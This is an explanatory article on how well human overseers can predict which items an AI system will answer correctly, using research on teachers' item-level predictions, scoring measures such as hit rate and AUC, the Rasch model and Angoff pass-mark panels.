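# How accurately human overseers can predict what an AI system will get right

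## What it means to predict a single answer

An item-level prediction is a judgment, made before seeing the answer, about whether a particular agent will get a particular item right. An item is one question or task that can be scored as right or wrong. Teachers make such predictions when they pick exercises for a pupil. Overseers, the people responsible for deciding when to rely on an AI system's work and when to check it, also make them, mostly without writing them down. They give the system the tasks they expect it to manage, check closely the work they expect to be bad, and let the rest through. Research on teachers' predictions goes back to the 1980s, and experiments in which people predict the answers of AI systems are much more recent.

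Suppose an editor has 100 AI-written summaries of the day's articles and time to check 15 of them closely against the originals. These numbers are plausible. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes the regional daily Bergens Tidende, where AI writes a short version of each finished story and an editor guesses that about one in ten needs a fix. (The newspaper helps fund Trattner's research centre.) Bergens Tidende doesn't have to choose which summaries to check, because the reporter who wrote each story can check its short version in anything from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. An editor who did not write the stories can't check them as quickly and must decide which 15 to read.

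### Three questions that people run together

A system's base rate is the share of all items that it gets right. In 2025, Bloomberg News said that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had taken down after publication. The two figures are compatible, since a failure rate of 1% produces 20 failures in every 2,000 summaries, but the base rate doesn't show which summaries failed. A base rate also depends on both the system and the set of items. A manager at the Norwegian media group Schibsted, speaking of AI-generated content in general, told Trattner that hallucinations, meaning made-up content, are "surprisingly common". The editor at Bergens Tidende wrote that they "almost never" occur in summaries of a text that a reporter has just finished.

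To predict a single answer, an overseer judges whether the system will get a particular item right before looking at its answer. An editor, for example, might know that a story is long and full of figures, and remember how the system has handled such stories before. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), a study of what language models can judge about themselves, uses the term "prospective" for a judgment of capability made before the attempt.

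Checking an answer means judging whether it is right after seeing it, as when an editor compares a summary with the original article. Checking draws on different evidence and skills than prediction does. An editor may know from experience that summaries of court reports tend to go wrong and still miss the error in today's summary. A reporter who sat through the trial may immediately spot an error that nobody would have predicted. A supervision error is a failure of checking, in which the overseer accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

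Studies often measure only the judgment made after the answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) criticizes research on language models' confidence in their own answers for mostly recording that confidence after the model has answered. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after answering, on 1,800 samples per subject area. Confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and more predictive of correctness in nearly all settings, though the gains were generally modest and were largest in mathematics. People's confidence in an AI can also change. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants rated their confidence in the AI before and after a planning task, and it rose more among those who had asked for its advice. So an experiment in which participants read the AI's answer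 first is weak evidence about how well they would have predicted whether it would be correct.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose the AI gets 90 of the 100 summaries right. Overseer A predicts "right" every time. Overseer B flags 15 summaries as likely to be wrong, and 5 of these are among the 10 real errors.

| Overseer B's prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 80 | 5 | 85 |
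| "Wrong" (flagged) | 10 | 5 | 15 |

The hit rate is the share of predictions that match the outcome. A's is 90%. B's is 85%, from 80 correct predictions of success and 5 correct predictions of failure. Despite the lower hit rate, B is clearly more useful to an editor who can check only some of the summaries. A's predictions don't help the editor choose which summaries to check, so an editor with time for 15 would have to pick them at random and could expect to find one or two errors. B flagged 15 summaries, and five of them (a third) are wrong, compared with 6% of the rest.

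Unlike A, B shows discrimination, meaning that B's predictions separate, to some degree, the items the AI gets right from those it gets wrong, whatever the base rate. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

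There are 90 × 10 = 900 ways to pair a right summary with a wrong one. Overseer B ranks a pair correctly by flagging only the wrong summary, which happens in 80 × 5 = 400 pairs. B gets 10 × 5 = 50 pairs backwards by flagging only the right summary. The other 450 are ties, because B flags both summaries or neither. With ties counting half, as is common, B's AUC is (400 + 225) / 900, or about 0.69. All of overseer A's pairs are ties, so A's AUC is exactly 0.5.

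An AUC of 0.69 is useful but far from good. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28%. The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who sets doubtful items aside for checking. Steyvers and colleagues asked people how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. The participants' judgments had an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 for three language models released from 2022 to 2024, while the models' internal probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same task. The participants saw the answer and an explanation, so their scores measure how well people check an answer, rather than how well they predict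 one.

The trap that A represents is old. According to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued 2,803 tornado forecasts in 1884, of which 100 called for a tornado, and claimed an accuracy of 95.6 to 98.6%. Tornadoes are so rare that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right about 98% of the time. Critics responded within six months, according to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996). Finley's forecasts still had some skill, which can be measured by taking the share of real events that the forecaster caught and subtracting the share of non-events that drew a false alarm. Finley scores 52% on this measure, according to *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre. Overseer B, who caught 50% of the errors and flagged 11% of the good summaries, scores 39%.

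*Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) had a language model predict which questions particular people had answered correctly. The model's hit rate was lower than if it had always predicted the more common outcome, and the paper concludes that the model could not reliably tell the items people knew from those they did not. That may well be true, but the comparison alone does not establish it, because B also scores below that baseline and still discriminates. Interpreting a hit rate requires knowing the base rate, but even the two together do not show whether a predictor discriminates.

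When overseers state probabilities instead of "right" or "wrong", their calibration is how closely those probabilities match the actual frequency of success. Of the items to which a calibrated overseer gives 80%, about 80% should turn out right. Calibration doesn't guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues describe a system that is correct 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify its errors. Overseer A could likewise be calibrated without identifying any errors by saying "90%" a hundred times. Overseer B would be calibrated by saying 67% for the flagged summaries and 94% for the others.

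Expected calibration error, a common measure of calibration, sorts predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps between stated and actual success rates, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. If B said 50% for the flagged items and 95% for the rest, the gaps would be about 17 points and 1 point, and the weighted average about 3 points. B's discrimination would not change, because the items would stay in the same order. The editor can use that order to decide where to start reading, but needs calibrated probabilities to judge when another check is no longer worth the time.

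### Ability, difficulty and the Rasch model

To predict well, an overseer needs some idea of the system's ability and the item's difficulty, which can be measured for people or for models. Human difficulty is the actual or expected share of people who fail an item. Model difficulty is the share of a model's attempts at the item that fail. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies two four-digit numbers as easily as it multiplies two by three, though most people would fail the first without paper. Language models' ratings of difficulty show a similar pattern. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) had models rate items from a large reading and writing test, and reports that as models became more capable, they treated most items as easy.

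The simplest way to combine ability and difficulty is the model of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the most basic member of a family that test designers call item response models. Each person gets one number for ability, each item gets one number for difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a person's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model* lists the chance as 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88% at two units higher, 95% at three units higher, and 27% at one unit lower.

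The formula assumes that each agent has a single ability, so an agent cannot be strong on one kind of item and weak on another within the same test. It also assumes that all agents share a single order of difficulty, so if one item is harder than another, it is harder for everyone. Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, wrote the odds of a right answer as the product of a factor for the person and a factor for the item's easiness, and conceded that the step might seem "rather bold, possibly even artificial". Taking logarithms turns this product into the difference in the formula above. The model further assumes that, once ability and difficulty are fixed, success on one item does not change the chance of success on the next.

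Because the model is bold, it can be tested. If *a* is the person's factor and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the easiness of two items, the chance of getting only the first item right is *ae*₁ / [(1 + *ae*₁)(1 + *ae*₂)]. The chance of getting only the second right is the same fraction with *ae*₂ on top. The ratio of these two chances is *e*₁/*e*₂, which doesn't depend on the person. If the items are one unit of difficulty apart, agents who solve exactly one of them should solve the easier one about 2.7 times as often as the harder one. This should hold for weak pupils, for strong pupils, and for an AI if it belongs on the same scale. Rasch proposed splitting the test-takers into groups by any criterion and checking whether the ratio stays the same.

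If the questions that are harder for people are also harder for an AI, an overseer can start from what people find hard, adjust for the AI's greater or lesser ability, and predict reasonably well. Predicting what an AI will find hard from what people find hard is called human projection. If the AI has a different order of difficulty, adjusting for ability won't make these predictions accurate. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that an AI can have blind spots in a task even when its overall score equals or exceeds a person's.

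Kelly and colleagues also used the same method to describe people's beliefs about an AI, measuring how able they think it is and how difficult they think each question is for it. On sets of 12 trivia questions, participants who had no feedback expected an AI to get 3.0 more right than they had themselves, and another person only 0.8 more. Separating perceived ability from perceived difficulty helps distinguish two kinds of mistake. An overseer who overrates a system's ability but ranks the items correctly by difficulty will be too confident about every item, but will still flag the likeliest errors first. An overseer who judges the ability correctly but ranks the items wrongly will know how many errors to expect but look for them in the wrong places. A few dozen scored items will do much to correct the first mistake, but the second is much harder to fix.

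Even an overseer who knows the system's ability and every item's difficulty can predict single answers only so well. If half the items lie three units below the system's ability and half lie one unit below it, the system gets about 84% right. This overseer could not expect to beat the hit rate from always predicting "right", and would reach an AUC of only about 0.71. A low AUC in an experiment can therefore mean that the participants judged badly, or that the items were too alike for anyone to do much better.

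### Why teachers are a natural comparison

Teachers face nearly the same problem. In *Is Secondary School Teacher Judgment Accuracy Related to the Development of Students' Reading Literacy?*, Karing, Pfost and Artelt had teachers predict whether each of several pupils would pass or fail each item of a reading test, then counted the matches. They call the result the task-specific hit rate, and it ranges from 51 to 79% in the studies they cite. They also observe that a teacher needs to know both the individual pupil and the task well to score high on this measure. An overseer likewise needs to know both the AI system and the task.

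The comparison is imperfect because teachers have two advantages over overseers of AI. A teacher has usually known the pupil for months, and the teachers in this study made their predictions at the end of the school year, whereas an overseer may be working with a model released last week. Pupils also resemble one another and their teacher far more than any of them resembles an AI, so a teacher who has watched one class struggle with an item has learned something about the next class. Overseers would therefore probably do worse on comparable items. However, an overseer can sometimes consult thousands of scored answers from the same system, more than any teacher has for a pupil.

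## How well teachers predict pupils' answers

Karing and colleagues studied 40 teachers of German at secondary schools in Bavaria and Hesse. The teachers had 18 years of experience on average, and the pupils were about 11 years old and at the end of fifth grade. Each teacher received a reading text with seven multiple-choice questions, ranging from easy to hard, and a list of seven pupils drawn at random from the class. The teacher marked whether each pupil would answer each question correctly, which makes 49 predictions per class.

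The teachers predicted 66% of the answers correctly. The best teacher reached 86% and the worst 40%. The researchers also ranked the pupils by how many questions their teacher expected them to pass, and compared this ranking with the pupils' order on the test. The correlation between the two, called rank-order accuracy, averaged only 0.19, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It ranged from −0.85, for a teacher whose order was almost reversed, to 0.93.

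Much of that range is probably due to chance. With seven pupils per class, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 even if every teacher were equally accurate, and the observed standard deviation was 0.51. Each teacher's hit rate is based on 49 predictions, so chance alone would give the hit rates a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with the observed 0.11. The teachers therefore probably did differ in how many answers they predicted correctly, but some of that difference may come from their pupils.

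### What the hit rates are worth

Karing and colleagues don't report what share of the pupils' answers were right, and without that base rate the teachers' 66% hit rate is hard to judge. We can roughly estimate the share because the study places pupils on a Rasch scale like the one in the previous section. Their average ability was 0.91. If the researchers set the average question difficulty to zero, as test designers often do, an average pupil would pass an average question about 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 75% for pupils at the Gymnasium, the academic track, and 58% for pupils at other schools. The true shares are probably a few points lower, since pupils and questions vary around their averages. The seven questions may also have been harder or easier than the whole test. These estimates are close to the teachers' hit rates of 70% at the Gymnasium and 56% elsewhere, so always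 predicting "pass" would probably have worked about as well in both places. The 14-point gap between the two groups of teachers could arise simply because Gymnasium pupils pass more questions.

The teachers may still have known something about which answers would be wrong. Karing, Rausch and Artelt (2024), in *Teacher Judgement Accuracy*, an overview of the long-running project behind this study, report the same hit rate of 66% for a sample of 64 teachers. On average, these teachers expected pupils to pass 8 percentage points more of the questions than the pupils did. These two figures give a rough estimate of how well the teachers could tell right answers from wrong ones at any given pass rate. If pupils passed 60% of the questions, the teachers predicted "pass" for about 78% of the right answers and 53% of the wrong ones, which is an AUC of about 0.63. If pupils passed 70%, the AUC falls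 to about 0.56. In both cases, the teachers had only a slight idea of which answers would be wrong.

German mathematics teachers did worse in COACTIV, a large study of teachers whose classes took part in the international PISA tests of 2003. Each teacher predicted whether seven randomly chosen pupils would solve two particular PISA tasks, and 51% of the predictions were correct. Binder, Krauss and colleagues (2018) note in *Diagnostic Skills of Mathematics Teachers in the COACTIV study* that guessing would produce almost exactly this result. Always predicting the more common of the two outcomes would be right at least half the time, so the teachers beat that baseline by at most one percentage point and may well have fallen short of it.

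Two American studies of primary teachers found much higher hit rates. Coladarci (1986) had eight teachers predict pupils' answers on a standardized test. *Teacher-Based Judgments of Academic Achievement*, a review of 16 studies by Hoge and Coladarci (1989), reports that they were right about 73% of the answers in reading comprehension, 74% in vocabulary, 76% in arithmetic computation and 70% in mathematical concepts. Demaray and Elliott (1998) asked 12 teachers in Wisconsin about 47 pupils and found a hit rate of 79%. Those pupils ranged from first to fourth grade and all took the same achievement test. Many of the predictions were probably easy, because a teacher can expect a first-grader to struggle with fourth-grade work without knowing much about that child.

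Demaray and Elliott also report a kappa of 0.67. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so this figure suggests that the teachers did far better than guessing. However, it does not quite fit the 79% hit rate, which cannot give a kappa above about 0.60 if all the predictions go into a single table of right and wrong. Demaray and Elliott may have averaged kappas across pupils, which can give a higher figure. Even a kappa somewhat below 0.60 would make this the best item-level result among these studies.

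Hit rates also depend on which pupils the teachers judge. In Coladarci's study, the teachers correctly predicted about 88% of the answers of the top quarter of pupils, but only about 60% of those of the bottom quarter. A teacher who always predicts success, as overseer A did, would produce a similar gap without judging individual pupils, because the hit rate for each pupil would equal that pupil's score. Ability and hit rate would then be perfectly correlated, and the correlation in Coladarci's data was not far from that, at between 0.78 and 0.89. Hoge and Coladarci therefore seem too quick to read the gap as evidence that the teachers were less able to judge weak pupils. Coladarci himself suspected a "response set", a habit of giving the same answer.

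Teachers' predictions could even be more informative for weak pupils than for strong ones, despite a lower hit rate. Suppose the top quarter got 88% of the items right and the bottom quarter 50%. A hit rate of 88% for the strong pupils would then be no better than their base rate, while 60% for the weak pupils would be ten points above theirs. In Demaray and Elliott's study, the difference in hit rates was much smaller, with 81% for pupils who scored above average and 77% for those below.

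### Why judgments of whole tests look better

Most studies of teachers' judgments measure how well teachers can tell which pupils will do well on a whole test, and teachers look much more accurate at this. Across the 16 studies that Hoge and Coladarci reviewed, the correlation between teachers' judgments and test scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.92, with a median of 0.66. Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller (2012) collected 75 later studies and found a median of 0.53 and a mean of 0.63.

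Part of the contrast with the item-level results comes from the scoring, because the same predictions can look mediocre when scored item by item and strong when added into totals. Coladarci's teachers correctly predicted 73% of the answers in reading comprehension. When Coladarci added up each teacher's predictions for each pupil, the totals correlated at 0.70 with the pupils' scores.

Karing and colleagues illustrate their measures with an invented class of seven pupils and seven questions, which also shows how adding up hides mistakes:

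| Pupil | Questions passed | Passes predicted | Correct predictions (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 27 | 32 | 28 |

The teacher expected pupil 5 to pass five of the seven questions, and the pupil passed four. The predicted total was off by only one, but the teacher was right about only two of the questions. The pupil failed three that the teacher expected them to pass and passed two that the teacher expected them to fail, so the errors almost cancelled out in the total. Over the whole class, the teacher got 28 of 49 predictions right (57%), one more than if they had predicted "pass" every time.

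Adding up answers into a test score also averages out the pupils' luck. Suppose one pupil has a 70% chance of passing any question on a test, another has a 50% chance, and a teacher knows these chances exactly. On a single question, the stronger pupil does better than the weaker one 35% of the time and worse 15% of the time, and otherwise they tie. The stronger pupil gets the higher score about 70% of the time on a test of seven questions, and about 98% of the time on a test of 50. So on a long test, the teacher's ordering of the two pupils will almost always match their scores. But the teacher's hit rate on individual answers doesn't improve, because the best available prediction is still right only 70% of the time for the stronger pupil and 50% for the weaker one.

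This also helps explain the low correlation of 0.19 in the study of German teachers. Karing and colleagues suspect that seven questions did not separate the pupils well enough. Demaray and Elliott found a correlation of 0.82 when they added up teachers' item predictions, but Karing and colleagues point out that they used 52 items and pooled pupils from different classes. Pooling can inflate a correlation, because teachers who know only that one class is much stronger than another will seem to rank pupils well, even if they cannot rank pupils within a class. The effect may be small, because the median correlation in Hoge and Coladarci's review was 0.64 for studies that pooled classes and 0.70 for those that did not.

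Researchers usually divide accuracy about totals into three components. Rank order is the correlation between predictions and results, which is about 0.4 in the invented class. Level is the difference between the average prediction and the average result. The invented teacher expected 32 passes and there were 27, an overestimate of 10 percentage points. Spread is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the results. In the example these are 2.51 and 2.27, a ratio of 1.1, so the teacher slightly exaggerated the differences between pupils. For the 64 real teachers, the correlation was 0.20, the overestimate was 8 percentage points and the ratio was 0.94.

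Among the real teachers, the measures of accuracy on these components correlated only weakly with each other (from −0.06 to 0.31), so a teacher who ranks pupils well may still expect too much of all of them. Even a teacher who judges rank order, level and spread perfectly may be poor at predicting single answers. If a pupil passes four questions out of seven, a teacher can correctly predict the total and still be wrong about six of the questions.

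Correlations don't measure how close predictions are to the actual scores, so teachers who rank pupils well can still be far off on the scores themselves. Feinberg and Shapiro (2009), in *Teacher Accuracy*, asked 74 teachers to predict the reading performance of average and weak pupils. The correlations were moderate to strong, but the teachers did poorly at predicting the actual scores. In COACTIV, teachers rated the achievement of their class on a five-point scale, from considerably below to considerably above the average for their type of school. The researchers divided the classes into five equal groups by their real results and compared these with the ratings. The teachers were off by 1.18 steps on average, barely better than the 1.2 steps they would have been off by if they had always ticked "average". That figure is 1.2 because the five groups are equally large and lie two, one, zero,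 one and two steps from the middle.

### Correcting for measurement error

Teachers may know their pupils better than the raw correlations suggest, because test scores are imprecise. A pupil who takes a similar test next week will get a somewhat different score, and no teacher can foresee the difference. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that is not noise of this kind. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without noise in either measure.

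Kaufmann (2024), in *Teachers’ judgment accuracy*, combined 122 studies covering almost 86,000 pupils and found an average correlation of 0.58. Among the studies that reported reliabilities, the average was 0.89 for teachers' judgments and 0.86 for the tests. The simple formula therefore gives a corrected correlation of 0.58 / √(0.89 × 0.86), or about 0.66, and Kaufmann's fuller calculation gives 0.65. Kaufmann expects the corrected correlation to be between 0.48 and 0.81 in most individual settings. Kaufmann's earlier re-analysis, *How accurately do teachers’ judge students?* (2020), covered only the studies from the 1989 review and raised their average from 0.65 to 0.80. Kaufmann concludes from both analyses that earlier reviews underestimated teachers' accuracy. The 2024 estimate is probably the better guide because it rests on more than seven times as many studies.

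Correcting for noise in the test makes sense when the aim is to find out how well teachers know what their pupils can do. But actual results include that noise, and single answers are the noisiest results, so even the uncorrected 0.58 overstates how well teachers can predict single answers.

### Which pupils teachers misjudge

Sometimes teachers only need to pick out the weakest pupils. In *Relative Bias in Teacher Judgments and Standardized Tests*, Kellaghan and Fontes (1989) asked teachers of Irish sixth-grade classes to name the pupils with literacy problems. The teachers named 11% of their pupils, and the researchers compared this list with the 11% who scored lowest on a reading test. The two lists had 108 pupils in common, while 102 were only on the teachers' list and 107 were only among the lowest scorers. The teachers therefore found half of the lowest scorers, whereas a list drawn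 at random would have found about one in nine. Some of the disagreement will come from errors in the test scores, since a pupil can have a bad day or make a few lucky guesses.

Errors like these are a bias only if they systematically affect one group. A teacher who expects lower scores from poorer pupils is not biased if those pupils do score lower by that amount. To show bias, a study has to compare pupils with the same actual achievement.

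In a study by Hoge and Butcher, which the 1989 review describes, 12 teachers estimated their pupils' results on a reading test. The pupils' actual results had by far the most weight in explaining the estimates (0.71 in standardized units), but IQ had a separate weight of 0.18. If two pupils had the same test score and one had an IQ one standard deviation higher, the teachers' estimate for that pupil was about 0.18 standard deviations higher. Four of the 12 teachers tended to overestimate pupils with high IQs. Some of this may not be bias. A test measures achievement imperfectly, so a high IQ can be a sign of knowledge that the test missed, and it is reasonable for a teacher to take it into account. The same doubt applies to any bias that remains after researchers control for a single test score.

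The evidence on gender is mixed. Three studies in the 1989 review tested whether gender affected the match between judgments and scores, and none found a significant effect. Kaufmann's 2024 analysis compared samples with different shares of girls and found nearly identical correlations of 0.59 to 0.60. But if teachers rated every girl slightly too high, they could still rank the girls correctly among themselves, and the boys too, so correlations can easily miss this bias. Studies that compare how high teachers rate boys and girls do find differences. The 2024 overview by Karing and colleagues describes German primary teachers whose judgments of boys and girls differed in mathematics and vocabulary, although the pupils' test results did not differ systematically.

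The same project found that primary teachers overestimated pupils from the upper half of the social scale, or at least underestimated them less than pupils from the lower half. The researchers found neither this social bias nor the gender bias among the secondary teachers who judged reading. That may be partly because the secondary sample included fewer disadvantaged pupils. Most pupils in its 40 classes attended a Gymnasium, and their families' average social status was clearly above the national average. The overview gives no effect sizes for the primary teachers, so it is unclear how many predictions these biases would change.

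The overview cites an experiment by Bonefeld, Dickhäuser and Karst (2020) in which trainee teachers judged pupils in a virtual classroom. The trainees judged pupils with an immigrant background less favourably than others, and girls less favourably than boys. Trainees have little else to go on when they have never taught a pupil, so experienced teachers who have known a class for months may well rely less on such categories. Westphal and colleagues (2021) found that teachers judged the mathematics of conscientious pupils more accurately.

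Teachers also seem to favour pupils who resemble them. Rausch and colleagues (2016) compared the personalities of teachers and pupils in 168 pairs from German classes and 241 from mathematics classes. Pupils who were more like their teacher did no better on the tests, but the teachers gave them slightly higher overall ratings. Similarity had no significant effect on the teachers' predictions of how pupils would do on particular tasks. The 2024 overview suggests that a specific task makes teachers think about the pupil's work and the task. If that is right, item-level predictions may be less accurate than overall ratings but less affected by this favouritism.

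Teachers' knowledge of a pupil's schoolwork has a stronger influence on their judgments. *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities* (Machts, Kaiser and colleagues, 2016) combined 33 studies in which teachers judged abilities other than school achievement. The average correlation between their judgments and tests of those abilities was 0.43. It was 0.50 for intelligence, 0.36 for giftedness and 0.34 for creativity. In some of the studies, teachers' judgments of intelligence had a correlation of 0.61 with school achievement, higher than with measured intelligence. Teachers see schoolwork every day and hardly ever see an intelligence test, so it is natural for them to infer intelligence from schoolwork, but this inference is wrong for pupils who are clever and do badly at school, or who are less clever and do well.

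Teachers are even less accurate at judging what pupils feel. In the German project, correlations between teachers' judgments and pupils' own reports ranged from 0.21 to 0.37 for interest in a subject and from 0.20 to 0.44 for test anxiety.

### What makes teachers more accurate

Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller found that teachers were more accurate if they knew which test their judgments would be compared with. Hoge and Coladarci found a similar but small advantage in the older studies. The median correlation with pupils' scores was 0.69 when teachers estimated results on the test itself and 0.62 when they gave a general rating of achievement.

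Specific judgments also did better than general ones in the meta-analysis by Südkamp and colleagues. In the 1989 review, simple ratings on a scale had the lowest median correlation, at 0.61, compared with 0.70 for item-by-item predictions that the researchers added up and 0.76 for rankings. The reviewers attribute this to teachers avoiding the ends of a rating scale, which leaves many pupils with the same rating.

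Asking teachers to predict answers to particular questions probably doesn't make them less accurate, even though two German studies found lower correlations for such predictions than for general ratings. In the sample of 64 teachers, general ratings of reading correlated 0.34 with test results, and predictions for single questions only 0.20. Karst and colleagues (2018) found correlations of 0.64 and 0.36 in mathematics. In the reading study, at least, the comparison was unequal, because the researchers checked the general ratings against the whole test and the specific predictions against only seven questions. A shorter test gives a lower correlation even if the teacher knows just as much. In the mathematics study, the specific judgments were also closer than the general ones to the actual level and spread of pupils' results. It takes many questions, though, before the benefit of asking about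 particular ones shows up in how teachers rank their pupils.

Accuracy varies less by subject than one might expect. Kaufmann found nearly the same accuracy in language and mathematics. Within mathematics, Coladarci's teachers were considerably better at predicting answers on computation than on concepts, which Coladarci thought was partly because computation gets more direct teaching. Another study in the 1989 review, by Hopkins, George and Williams, found correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 for reading, language and mathematics, but 0.64 for social studies and 0.60 for science.

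Primary teachers are more accurate than teachers at a Gymnasium. In the German project the difference was 0.55 to 0.60 standard deviations for mathematics, vocabulary and text comprehension. This may be because of their training or because abilities vary more in a primary class. Very strong and very weak pupils are easy to tell apart, and extreme scores also raise a correlation for statistical reasons, so it is hard to know how much of the advantage is skill.

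The project found no reliable link between primary teachers' accuracy and their years of experience, how long they had taught the class, their further training or their confidence in their own judgment. The researchers also tested 44 teachers of German on what makes texts and questions difficult and which reading strategies they require. The scores did not correlate significantly with how accurately the teachers judged 233 pupils. With so few teachers, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one.

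Differences in accuracy between teachers nonetheless persist to some extent. When the researchers measured primary teachers again about six months later, the correlation between their earlier and later accuracy was between 0.38 and 0.57 for mathematics, vocabulary and text comprehension. But an earlier study by Lorenz and Artelt (2009) found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.18 between primary teachers' accuracy in arithmetic and in language. *Content-specificity of teachers' judgment accuracy regarding students' academic achievement* (Kolovou, Naumann and colleagues, 2021) looked within single subjects, using data from 109 secondary teachers and a statistical model that allows for measurement error. It found that teachers' accuracy in areas such as reading and listening comprehension was substantially correlated but still distinct. A teacher's record of judging pupils well in one part of a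 subject is therefore some evidence of how well they judge the other parts, but very little evidence of how well they judge a different subject.

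## How well people judge the difficulty of a question

A teacher who knows a pupil well can still get a prediction wrong by misjudging how hard the question is. Exam boards rely on judgments of difficulty when they set pass marks, so researchers have often compared these judgments with candidates' results.

Many boards set the pass mark with a method that William Angoff described in 1971. The pass mark is meant to be the score of a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), a review of the method, describes the usual steps. A panel of subject experts imagines 100 candidates who would barely meet the standard. Working alone, each judge estimates how many would answer each question correctly. A judge's estimates, written as proportions, add up to the score that judge expects from a barely competent candidate. The pass mark is the average of these scores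 across the panel.

Exam boards vary the procedure. *Standard maintaining by expert judgment on multiple-choice tests* (Curcin, Black and Bramley, 2009) describes the version used by OCR, a British board. Five to eight teachers or question writers first make their estimates alone. They then discuss the questions while looking at candidates' actual results, and may change their estimates. Another panel decides the final pass mark.

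This invented example has three judges and five questions. The last column shows how many of 100 barely competent candidates actually answer each question correctly.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Panel average | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| 2 | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 25 | 40 | 35 | 30 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
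| Expected score | 2.70 | 2.50 | 3.05 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

The panel's expected score, and therefore the pass mark, was exactly right because its errors on individual questions cancelled out, as they did in teachers' predictions of test totals. The panel's estimate was 25 points too low on question 3 and 20 points too high on question 5.

Angoff first suggested a simpler method, in which judges predict whether an imaginary, barely competent candidate would answer each question correctly. The version with percentages came from a footnote and became the standard. A yes-or-no answer is easier to give but loses information. If a barely competent candidate has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, a judge who sensibly answers "yes" every time will set the pass mark at 100%.

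### Getting the order right and getting the level right

Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, tested whether people can make the estimates that the method requires. They asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to estimate how their own pupils, 724 in all, would do on each question of a 50-question science test. The teachers' estimates for all their pupils were more accurate than those for a borderline group, but neither set was very accurate. Exam panels have a harder task because they have to imagine their candidates. According to Ricker, Impara and Plake later attributed the poor results to a lack of training and practice.

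Ricker also cites a more favourable result by Goodwin (1999), in which the average difference between estimated and actual success rates was 3 percentage points. But overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in this average too, as they do in the table above, where the average difference is zero although the panel was off by 14 points on a typical question.

Judges seem to be better at ordering questions by difficulty than at estimating how many candidates will answer each one correctly. Brandon, who reviewed the research on Angoff panels in 2004, was reasonably confident that judges get the order right but concluded that their estimates probably differ too often from the actual values. Curcin and colleagues cite earlier work in which about half of the estimates for individual questions were inaccurate.

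Judges are only moderately good even at ranking questions by difficulty. In *Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests*, Bramley (2020) takes 0.6 as a typical correlation between panels' estimates and actual difficulty. If both follow a bell curve, a panel with that correlation will put about 70% of randomly chosen pairs of questions in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Judges also tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy questions and underestimate that of hard ones, so their estimates are too close together.

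Bramley simulated how errors in judging question difficulty affect the pass mark a panel sets for a 60-mark test. When the correlation between judged and actual difficulty was 0.6, the pass mark was within one mark of the correct value only about half the time and off by three marks or more about a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that judges got the average difficulty and the spread right, so real panels would probably do worse.

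If people are better at comparing questions than at estimating percentages, it might help to ask only for comparisons. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) examines six mathematics papers for the GCSE, the exam that pupils in England take at 16. Experts had compared the questions in pairs, choosing the harder one each time, and more than 5,000 candidates had taken each paper. The correlation between the experts' order and the candidates' results ranged from 0.26 to 0.57. Benton then drew single candidates at random and used each one's marks as a measure of difficulty. In most cases, one candidate's marks were about as informative as the experts' combined judgments. Five candidates' marks were almost certain to be more informative.

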